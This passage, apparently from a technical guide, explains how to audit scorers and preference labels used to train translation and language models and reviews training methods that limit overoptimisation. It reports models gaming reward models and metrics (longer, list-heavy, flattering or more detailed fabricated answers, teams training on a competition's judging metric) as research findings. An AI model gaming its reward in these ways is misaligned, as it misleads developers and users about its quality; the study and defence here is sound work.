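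That combination did not prevent a large mismatch between the automatic and human rankings. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system whose training included preference optimisation, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluation placed it considerably lower than the best systems. It was still a good system, in the top group for 10 language pairs among entries limited to open models of at most 20 billion parameters.

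The mismatch alone doesn't show that preference optimisation was the cause, because the system was also trained in other ways. However, the organisers found that some teams had used the competition's own judging method as a training reward, which is a direct case of metric interference. The organisers had included that method partly to reduce the bias towards systems that use metrics to choose their outputs.

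Algharb combined preference optimisation with metric-based selection during development and still took sole first place in the human ranking for English–Chinese. But the automatic ranking was not a reliable way to distinguish a system that had become much better from one that had mainly improved its metric scores.

Human ratings contain errors too. The correlation between annotators' ratings was only 0.23 for English–Chinese, compared with 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. But the annotators' errors are unlikely to match those of the metrics that shaped the systems, so they mostly add noise, which more ratings can reduce.

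In 2025, the automatic ranking also decided which systems people would evaluate, normally 18 per language pair, so human judges might never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated. In March 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would evaluate all the systems in that year's competition, though WMT (2026) allows an exception for obviously bad ones. *Pearmut*, a 2026 paper on software for human evaluation, lists the 2026 findings as still to appear, so it is not yet known whether metric-tuned systems fall in the 2026 human ranking too.

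The reference translations in the 2026 competition could also distort the scores. WMT says that, in its task for evaluating metrics, the references will be machine output that people have corrected, or that a program has selected and reviewed. If a learned metric makes the selection, a system tuned on that metric may resemble the reference for reasons unrelated to quality. Even chrF, which is not a learned metric, could then give that system a higher score.

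## Auditing a scorer and its labels

A scorer's own ratings cannot reveal its errors, and related metrics may share them, so an audit needs people. The table lists five steps in order. A team can finish the first four before paying for a full training run.

| Step | What goes in | What the team computes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Random training pairs, judged by people | Share of labels that match people's choices | A scorer too weak for these outputs | Rare errors, slight biases |
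| 2. Minimal edits | Good outputs with one thing changed | Change in score | Blind spots and biases the team thought of | Those it did not think of |
| 3. Regression | All the labels and a sample of human ones | Weight of each surface feature in both | Biases present in the labels | Features that nobody measured |
| 4. Small-scale optimisation | Top-scored outputs from ever larger batches, or a short training run | Human ratings as the score rises | Errors that appear only under selection | Outputs too rare to sample |
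| 5. Before and after | Both models' outputs for new inputs | Blind win rate, failure counts | Harm that training did | Failures too rare for the sample |

### Agreement with people on the training pairs

The team draws about 300 pairs at random from the finished dataset, hides the labels and shuffles the outputs within each pair. Two people independently pick the better output and note whether each one is acceptable. The team then counts how often the scorer's label matches a person's choice. For an agreement rate $p$ over $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

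$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.
$$

With 300 pairs and 74% agreement, the margin of error is 5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 75 pairs it is 10 points, so a team that wants a separate figure for each of four languages needs about 300 pairs per language to keep the 5-point margin.

A second person labels the same pairs because people also make mistakes. If each person picks the truly better output with probability $h$, and their mistakes are independent, two people agree with probability $h^2+(1-h)^2$. A scorer with true accuracy $a$ agrees with one of them with probability $ah+(1-a)(1-h)$. If two people agree on 84% of pairs, $h$ is 0.91, and if the scorer agrees with one of them on 74%, its true accuracy is about 79%.

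It matters that the sample comes from the training pairs, because the same scorer can look excellent on one set of outputs and useless on another. Let the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ and true quality one of $\sigma_G$. In the normal model used earlier, the correlation between score and quality, and the chance of picking the better of two random outputs, are

$$
\rho=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_e^2}}, \qquad P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.
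$$

Suppose the scorer's error has a standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of 10 points on a 100-point scale. On a test set that runs from gibberish to excellent translations, the standard deviation of true quality, $\sigma_G$, might be 20. The correlation is then 0.89, and the scorer picks the better output 85% of the time. Among good translations of one sentence, $\sigma_G$ might be only 2, so the correlation falls to 0.20 and the scorer picks the better output 56% of the time. A developer who saw only the 0.89 would not know that the scorer does little better than chance on pairs of good translations, which are the pairs that matter.

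Pooling different inputs can also mislead. If a QE metric has learned only that long technical sentences tend to get poor translations, its scores will correlate with human ratings across sentences even though it can't rank two translations of the same sentence. The team should compare outputs only within an input, as MT-Pref's linguists did, and break the results down by score gap and by quality.

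Agreement also treats every mistake as equally bad. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions for a language model that judges whether an AI agent completed its task. The two did not differ significantly in overall agreement with the true outcomes, but one had a false-pass rate of 17.3% and the other 11.5%. A false pass is a failed run that the judge counted as a success. The false-pass rate is the right thing to measure, since a false pass lets a broken agent through while a false fail only leads to a retry. But the evidence is weak, because the difference comes from only three runs. All three went in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in four.

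### Benchmark scores as a substitute

A public benchmark is a ready-made agreement test for comparing scorers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including maths, factual accuracy and safety. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One area tests for label bias with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer loses marks if it separates two right answers by more than it separates right from wrong. Reward models typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

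Malik and colleagues tested what the benchmark score predicts by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results. Scores on an older benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also tracked best-of-*n* gains in code and maths. But the 113 models ranged from poor to very good, and a correlation over that range is a weak guide to choosing among the top few, for the same reason as with translations.

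Benchmark scores were much worse at predicting training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO on a model that averaged 54.1 on their tests. DPO on comparable preference data brought that model to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about the same level. Others, some with top benchmark scores, often failed to improve it because they started from a different base model or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

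*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), several studies have observed that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models. Malik and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the spread of a reward model's scores across the trained model's outputs also matters. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every output provides little to learn from in reinforcement learning.

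The negative correlation is the most relevant of these results for preference labels, because that experiment used DPO on pairs that the reward models had labelled. But it concerns the first RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 with best-of-*n* and PPO results, not DPO. I would use a benchmark to rule out weak scorers and ignore differences of a few points among strong ones.

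Test items can also contain shortcuts, which are surface features that predict the label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for detecting such features, found them in five of RewardBench 2's six areas. In the safety area, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the correct response, because each item has one response that declines the request and three that comply. A scorer that always favoured refusals would get full marks there, but it would also teach a model to refuse harmless requests.

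### Minimal edits

In the second step, the team takes 100 to 200 good outputs, changes one thing in each and scores both versions. In a translation, the change might be a wrong number, a wrong name or a missing "not". In a chat answer, it might be padding, bullet points or flattery that leaves the content the same. For audio, the team can join two recordings in the opposite order.

The size of the score change means little by itself, as COMET's small penalty for wrong numbers showed. The team should also measure how much a harmless rewording changes the score, and treat any error that lowers the score by less than that as a blind spot.

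In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response wins, such as adding quotation marks, typos or paraphrases. In the original maths items, every right answer appeared in a LaTeX box and every wrong one under an "# Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so the model had been relying partly on format to pick the right answer. Among seven reward models that output a score, the one most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

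Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was less accurate on the original items than an ordinarily trained model in all four categories. But when each model picked the best of 64 responses, the more stable model's picks won more often, and across all their alignment tests it won up to 59% of comparisons. Stability under harmless edits was a better guide here than benchmark accuracy, though this is only one pair of reward models and a language model judged the responses.

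It isn't always obvious whether an edit makes an output worse, so stylistic edits need human votes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people voted on each pair. Taken together, reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. For lists, the reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Language-model judges picked the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since it is hard to choose between two answers with the same content, and three votes don't reliably show which one people prefer.

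A language model usually writes the edited versions, and it may also polish the text while adding a feature such as jargon. The polish, rather than the jargon, may then raise the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites, so that both versions had the rewriter's polish.

The team should also test the edits on the kind of input it works with. On a broad mix of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led RewardBench 2, favoured bold text but not lists. On requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well.

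### Automated searches for biases

That last result comes from Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, who tried to overcome the main weakness of edit tests, which is that people test only the biases they think of. Their method works as follows:

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests features that high-scoring ones share.
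3. A rewriter adds each feature to some answers and removes it from others. The bias strength is the average difference in reward, $R(A)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{with}})-r(x,y_{\text{without}})]$.
4. A strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model likes it and the judge does not.
5. A language model proposes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

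The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a strict statistical test on new prompts. One chain of variations began with spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalized. The chain then moved to repeated words, which the model penalized more, and then to extra spaces between words, which it rewarded. In that round, the judge preferred the version with extra spaces only 22% of the time. A checklist of suspected biases would probably have missed this one.

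More worryingly, for questions about invented events, adding specific false details raised the average reward by 2.52, but the judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time. A model trained on labels based on this reward would learn to make its fabrications more detailed.

Wang and colleagues also planted known biases in a reward model to see whether the method could find them. It did so even when the bias was weak compared with other influences on the score. The share of sampled answers that had the feature targeted by the bias mattered more. If almost all or almost none had it, the method often failed to suggest it.

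Because the search uses a language model in place of people, it can't find a bias that this model shares. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in language models used as judges, partly avoids this problem by counting the judge's errors on questions with known correct answers, but this works only where such answers exist. A first search can be quick. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), explanations of 50 scored pairs yielded six suspected biases, including one towards prestigious-sounding language. Searches like these are worth running on good scorers too, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports persistent biases in a set of five reward models, four of them at or near the top of RewardBench 2.

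### Regression on the labels

Edits show what a scorer would reward if a feature appeared. The third step measures what the labels in the dataset do reward. For each pair, let $z$ be the difference between the two outputs in some feature, such as the number of list items, and $\ell$ the difference in word count. The team fits

$$
P(\text{first output chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma\,\ell)
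$$

to the scorer's labels, and again to human labels for a random sample of the same pairs. With $z$ scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.4 means that raising $z$ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of being chosen by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. A large gap between the scorer's coefficient and the human one indicates label bias.

The comparison is necessary because people have surface preferences too. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), response length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature measured, even after accounting for the prompt, the model and the order of the answers. A positive length coefficient in the scorer's labels is therefore not a fault by itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their edited pairs. Their five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong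 reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward model tended to choose responses with features that people mildly disliked.

The baseline also depends on who provides the human labels, so a team should get them from people like those who will use the model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applied this regression to seven preference datasets. A small neural network learned the features from the data, finding 32 recurring kinds of difference between paired responses in each dataset, and a language model described each one in words. Users of LMArena, formerly LMSYS Arena, favoured answers with headings, lists and bold text by 19 percentage points and disfavoured refusals by 31. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, while the annotators of two other datasets disliked them.

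On average, these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels, so even a good list misses much of what drives preferences. The regression can't detect the effect of a feature that never differs within a pair. If every candidate translation is formal, the labels contain no evidence about formality. The regression also has trouble separating features that occur together, such as length and thoroughness, and the edits distinguish those more clearly.

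The number of human labels limits the precision. The coefficient for a standardised feature has a margin of error of about 0.03 with 20,000 scorer labels, about 0.23 with 300 human labels, and 0.12 with 1,000 human labels.

### Small-scale optimisation against the scorer

The earlier steps test the scorer on ordinary outputs, and the fourth tests it on the outputs it scores highest. For each of a few hundred new inputs, the team draws 256 outputs and picks the highest-scoring one among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Human raters then judge these winners in random order, without seeing the scores. The winner's KL divergence from the model rises from 0.6 nats with 4 outputs to 4.5 with 256, so a single set of samples covers a wide range of optimisation pressure.

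If the human ratings rise with the score, selection is still finding better outputs. If they level off or fall while the score rises, the team has found the start of overoptimisation for this model and scorer. The English–Japanese test with 1,024 candidates showed that ratings do not always fall. The raters should also record the kind of error in each bad winner, because a new kind that becomes more common as the batches grow is a clearer warning than a small drop in the average rating.

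A short training run can reach outputs that selection can't. The team trains on a small part of the data, with a loose KL limit so that faults develop quickly, and reads outputs from several points in the run. Simple statistics such as output length, language and variety help show where to look. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one language model against reward models of several sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the outputs grew longer as the reward rose, while with the 72-billion-parameter one their length stayed much more stable. The paper also concludes that such weaknesses mattered more for the outcome than RewardBench scores did.

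### The model before and after training

In the last step, people compare the trained model's outputs with the original model's on about 300 new inputs, without knowing which model produced which. When the two models are about equally good, the win rate from 300 comparisons has a margin of error of 6 percentage points, so this sample can confirm a clear improvement but not a slight one.

A win rate is nearly blind to rare disasters. A model that improves 60% of its outputs a little and ruins 1% will win easily. The chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs at rate $q$ in $n$ outputs is

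$$
1-(1-q)^n.
$$

If a failure occurs in 1% of outputs, a team that checks 300 outputs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 0.1%, the same chance requires about 3,000 outputs. Finding no failures in 300 outputs shows only that the true rate is probably below 1%. Measuring a change in the rate takes far more outputs. A team needs about 2,300 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%.

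No team will read thousands of outputs by hand for every fault, but programs can check them for the wrong language, mismatched numbers, repetition or unusual length, and people can then examine the ones they flag. To look for faults that no program can find, the team can choose inputs where those faults would occur, such as sentences with a negation.

### A complete audit with invented numbers

*Every figure in this example is invented, except the linguists' pace at the end.* A team wants to improve a model that translates German railway announcements into English. It samples eight translations of each of 20,000 announcements, scores them with a QE metric, and pairs each announcement's highest-scoring translation with its lowest-scoring one.

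Two translators judge 300 random pairs. They agree on 84% of all pairs, but on only 70% of the pairs where both translations are acceptable.

| Invented pairs | Number | Label matches the first translator | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 74% | 69–79% |
| Both translations acceptable | 110 | 55% | 45–64% |
| At least one unacceptable | 190 | 85% | 80–90% |

The metric reliably rejects bad translations, but its choice between two acceptable ones may be no better than chance. Correcting for the translators' own disagreements raises its agreement with them only from 55% to 57%.

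**Minimal edits.** The team makes each change below to 200 correct translations.

| Invented edit | Average change in score | Edited version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 0.030, up or down | 50% |
| Wrong noun | −0.110 | 2% |
| Missing "not" | −0.025 | 24% |
| Wrong time | −0.012 | 36% |
| "19:15" correctly changed to "7:15 p.m." | +0.020 | 71% |

The metric deducts less for a missing "not" or a wrong time than it does for a rewording, so it penalizes both errors too little. It also gives higher scores to times written in the 12-hour format, which looks harmless.

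The regression coefficient for word count is 0.40 in the metric's labels and 0.04 (with a margin of 0.23) in the translators' labels. The metric therefore favours longer translations more than people do. A program finds 640 pairs in which exactly one translation has a wrong time. The metric's labels favour the translation with the wrong time in 371 of them, or 58%, while translators chose it in 6 of the 100 pairs they saw.

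This is surprising, because the edits showed that a wrong time lowers the score. It happens because the model makes most of its mistakes with times when converting them to the 12-hour clock, such as turning "19:15" into "5:15 p.m.", and the metric rewards the 12-hour format more than it penalizes the error. Both tests were needed to explain the problem.

**Small-scale optimisation.** Translators rate the top-scored outputs for 300 new announcements.

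| Invented batch size | Average metric score | Average human rating | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 71 | 42 of 300 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 77 | 30 of 300 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 80 | 27 of 300 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 80 | 33 of 300 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 77 | 48 of 300 |

The dataset picks the best of eight candidates, which is well within the useful range. But the metric's score keeps rising after the human rating has peaked, and with 256 candidates, nearly half the serious errors are wrong times.

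The team trains a trial model on the unchanged labels, and the translators compare it blind with the old model on 300 announcements. They prefer the trial model's version 150 times and the old model's 90 times, with 60 ties, which is a clear improvement. They also notice 3 wrong times from the old model and 8 from the trial model, a difference that could be chance. The program then checks 3,000 announcements and finds 30 wrong times from the old model and 81 from the trial model, a difference too large to be chance. The counts of missing negations in the 300 announcements, 1 for the old model and 2 for the trial model, are too small to show whether the models differ on that error.

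The new model won the comparison by a wide margin, and it writes better English. But a railway should not use it, because it is nearly three times as likely to give a passenger the wrong time.

The audit took about 3,500 human ratings, counting each judgement of a pair as two ratings. At the pace of MT-Pref's linguists, that would take under 40 hours, while rating all 160,000 candidate translations would have taken at least 1,600 hours.

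### Outputs that do not exist yet

Tests run before training use outputs that the current model produces or that someone writes for the test, but training can make quite different outputs common. Suppose the scorer overrates a kind of output that occurs once in a million samples. Drawing 256 outputs for each of 300 inputs gives 76,800 samples, with only a 7% chance that at least one is of that kind. A team could have read thousands of ordinary translations without seeing the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded.

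DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't remove this uncertainty, because its loss depends only on the outputs in the pairs. When training makes both the chosen and the rejected output less likely, as it did in some of the translation and audio runs, the lost probability has to go to other outputs. Those outputs may appear in neither the dataset nor the audit, in which case they have no preference labels.

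An audit can find more faults by actively searching for bad outputs that score well. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model to search for its own blind spots, without a list of suspected features. Such a search can prove that a blind spot exists but can't prove that none remain. It can also find faults that never matter. Wang and colleagues note that a language model may never learn to exploit some of the biases they found, because it is so unlikely to produce the text those biases favor.

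A team can find out which of these faults the trained model has picked up only by examining that model's outputs, and the findings no longer apply after the next round of training. If the team labels new pairs in every round, it therefore has to repeat at least the blind comparison and the failure checks each time, with new inputs.

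## Training methods that limit the damage

The hypothetical railway team now knows that its metric rewards the 12-hour clock and lets wrong times through. Length and language filters would not catch a wrong time in a translation that is of normal length and in the right language. Pairing it with a moderately bad output instead of a terrible one would not help either, because it can win as easily against both. Wrong times are also common enough that a limit on KL divergence would barely restrain them. Other methods change the scores, the loss or how human effort is used, and each works against only some kinds of error.

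### Combining several scorers

If one scorer overrates an output by accident, a second scorer may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining $k$ scorers:

$$
R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{cautious}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).
$$

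The worst-case rule gives an output a high score only if every scorer rates it highly. The cautious rule subtracts a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, from the average score when the scorers disagree.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's gold-model design, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Their five proxies learned from the same labels and differed only in random seed. In picking the best of up to 12,500 outputs, all three rules for combining the proxies' scores beat the average single proxy by about 30% on the gold score. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the advantage grew to about 75%, but the plain average overoptimised, while the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably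 reduced the quality of its outputs.

This design favors ensembles because different seeds produce errors that differ at least partly between proxies, and the gold model could not reveal an error that it shared with all of them.

| Translation | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Garbled | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
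| Fluent, wrong year | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Scorer A alone would select the garbled translation. Either combination of the scorers rejects it but selects the translation with the wrong year instead. Penalising disagreement doesn't help, because both scorers give that translation the same score.

More generally, write each scorer's error as $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to both scorers and $u_j$ is peculiar to one. If the three parts are independent, the average of two scores has an error variance of

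$$
\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho_e}{2},
$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of one scorer and $\rho_e$ the correlation between the two scorers' errors. With $\rho_e=0.5$, averaging removes a quarter of the variance. Adding more scorers of the same kind can never remove more than half, which is what two scorers with unrelated errors would achieve. For a metric that has a correlation of 0.34 with quality and labels the best and worst of six outputs, a second scorer with $\rho_e=0.5$ would raise label accuracy from 74% to 77%. A second scorer with unrelated errors would raise it to 81%.

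The benefit for training is smaller than even those gains suggest, because a single scorer's random errors mostly cancel over thousands of pairs. A second scorer helps mainly by diluting a bias that only the first one has.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can find the common part $c$ from the scores alone. If every scorer overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

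Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much it matters whether the reward models in an ensemble share their pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into several reward models. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they disagreed about the outputs that selection favoured, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Summaries of Reddit posts selected using the average score of five reward models with different pretraining won 90% of comparisons with the original model's summaries. The win rate was 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a single one. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences decided these comparisons, so it may have shared some errors with the ensemble.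 Judgments from a separate language model also favoured ensembles, though they indicated more reward hacking in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's scores did.

The ensembles did not stop the model from exploiting biases shared by all their members. In reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the preferred and rejected answers in the training data were lists. Training for overall quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is harder to fault.

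Newer work also finds limited gains from combining scorers. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four scorers were about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned scorer, whose noise looks like an error shared by all four. In a second test, on maths problems with checkable answers, five scorers together picked a correct solution about 3 percentage points more often than single scorers did, and no more complex way of combining them clearly beat a plain average. The model they tested solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test had little power to distinguish between the combining rules. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against a panel of evaluators still collapsed late in training, with its accuracy on maths problems falling while the panel's reward kept rising.

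To reduce computing costs, developers have built ensembles whose members have a lot in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several such designs, including one in which a single large network feeds several small scoring layers. These designs make sense when a scorer has to rate new outputs throughout training. In a fixed preference dataset, each output needs scoring only once, so a team can usually run scorers with different designs and training data. Averaging BLEURT with COMET, for example, was enough to eliminate the hotel reviews. Before taking a minimum, the team has to put the scores on a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the scores from a reward model trained on comparisons can all be shifted by any constant for a given prompt, so the minimum is meaningless if the constants differ between models.

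### Training on the score gap

Preference labels treat a lead of 0.01 like a lead of 0.33. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, keep the lead and train the model to reproduce it:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\,[h(y_1)-h(y_2)]\big)^2\Big].
$$

Here $r$ is the scorer's rating and $h$ is the log ratio from the DPO loss. At $\beta=0.1$, a rating lead of 0.33 multiplies the probability ratio of the two outputs by 27, and a lead of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.1. IPO is the special case in which every chosen output is rated 1 and every rejected output is rated 0.

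This fixes the problem that binary labels caused in Gans's three-answer example, because the bad answer's 0.02 lead no longer counts as a full win.

The finite target also removes a fault in DPO. Fisch and colleagues prove that the DPO loss can reach its minimum while the model puts almost all its probability on outputs that are not in the dataset, if the model is flexible enough and no output is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. Changing β affects how quickly training reaches this result but does not rule it out.

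A second version uses several scorers to guard against a bad one. It aims to train a model that improves on the reference model even according to the least favourable scorer in the set. In practice, the loss compares the model with whichever scorer it matches best and adds a penalty for making the reference model's usual outputs unlikely.

To test both versions, Fisch and colleagues relabelled a summarisation dataset with a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full data. The five-scorer version used reward models trained on differently skewed samples. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the five-scorer version was generally best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from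 a single scorer did best. On a dialogue dataset with no added skew, the gain over DPO was small. A language model judged the five-scorer version better than the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO better than the starting model in 64.2%.

The experiment skewed the choice of pairs, but each label still agreed with the reward model that later graded the results. It therefore shows that distillation can handle an unrepresentative sample, but not that it can handle a scorer that ranks the wrong output higher. A large error in the score passes directly into the distillation target. With a weak metric, most of the winner's lead is error, so preserving its exact size preserves little information about quality. The scale also matters, because a COMET lead of 0.33 has no natural meaning as a reward. A team should first use human labels to convert the score into the probability that a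 person would prefer one output, then use the log odds of that probability as the target.

### Giving less weight to thinly supported labels

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two types of reward hacking that can arise when the dataset barely covers some outputs. In Type I, a poor output looks good because it won one of its few comparisons by chance, and the model learns to produce it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an output whose reward is one unit lower than its competitor's still wins 27% of the time. In Type II, a good output loses by chance, and the model unlearns something it already did well. They prove that DPO, IPO and several related methods can suffer both types, even when the model stays close to its starting point.

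Their method, POWER-DL, has one remedy for each. The POWER part maximises

$$
\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}+\frac1{|y_w|}-\frac1{|y_l|}\right]\right)+\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|},
$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an output and $\eta$ sets the strength of the last term. That term rewards imitation of the chosen outputs, so an output that won a single lucky comparison cannot easily overwhelm one that appears often. Dividing by length discourages padding.

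The DL part, for dynamic labels, lets the labels drift during training. Each label $l$ starts at 1, meaning full trust in the recorded winner, and moves a little at every step towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the model:

$$
l_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,l_t+\gamma\,\bar l_t.
$$

For a pair whose recorded winner always won, $\bar l_t$ is the model's current probability that the winner is better. If that probability is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the label falls from 1 to 0.93 after one step. If few other pairs support the recorded preference, the label falls towards 0.3 before the model has changed much, and the pair loses its influence. If many comparisons support it, the model learns the preference before this happens.

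Rashidinejad and Tian trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on four sets of preference pairs. Two sets used answers already in a dataset. The other two paired the model's own answers that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The table gives win rates in percent, with AlpacaEval adjusted for length.

| Preference pairs | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, POWER-DL | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, POWER-DL |
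|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing answers | 18.5 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2 prompts, own answers | 40.9 | 47.2 | 29.6 | 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, existing answers | 22.5 | 27.0 | 13.3 | 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, own answers | 44.2 | 49.0 | 38.4 | 41.5 |

The headline gains of 13.0 and 11.5 points come from the top row. Where an automatic scorer made the labels, the gains were 4.5 to 6.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 to 5.2 on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, and adjusting for length does not remove a judge's bias toward bold text, which ArmoRM shares. Better evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers. In every setting, POWER-DL roughly kept the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K or improved it by up to 7 points, while some rival methods lowered it considerably.

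POWER-DL deals with sampling error in small samples, which is not the main weakness of a scorer that can label a million pairs. If the scorer prefers the wordier output in thousands of similar pairs, the data will support that preference well and the dynamic labels will preserve it. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interaction between sampling error and a wrong reward to future research.

### Subtracting a known bias

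When an audit has identified a bias, the loss can correct for it directly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. Working through the DPO derivation again gives

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]+\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big).
$$

The added term accounts for the part of the preference that length explains, so the model fits only the rest. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.38 if the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

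Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, yet plain DPO produced answers about twice as long. The correction removed most of that growth without significantly changing the win rate. Among models with the same average answer length, the corrected ones had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge, and since it tends to favour long answers, its bias is unlikely to explain an advantage for the shorter ones.

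Length-regularised DPO has not always worked well. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, its length-controlled win rate was lower than plain DPO's in all four settings, by 0.1 to 7.5 points. They were testing it as a rival to their own method, and a poor choice of $\alpha$ might explain some of the loss, but a correction for length should at least have done well on a measure that controls for length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss computes the likelihood of long answers. It reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter.

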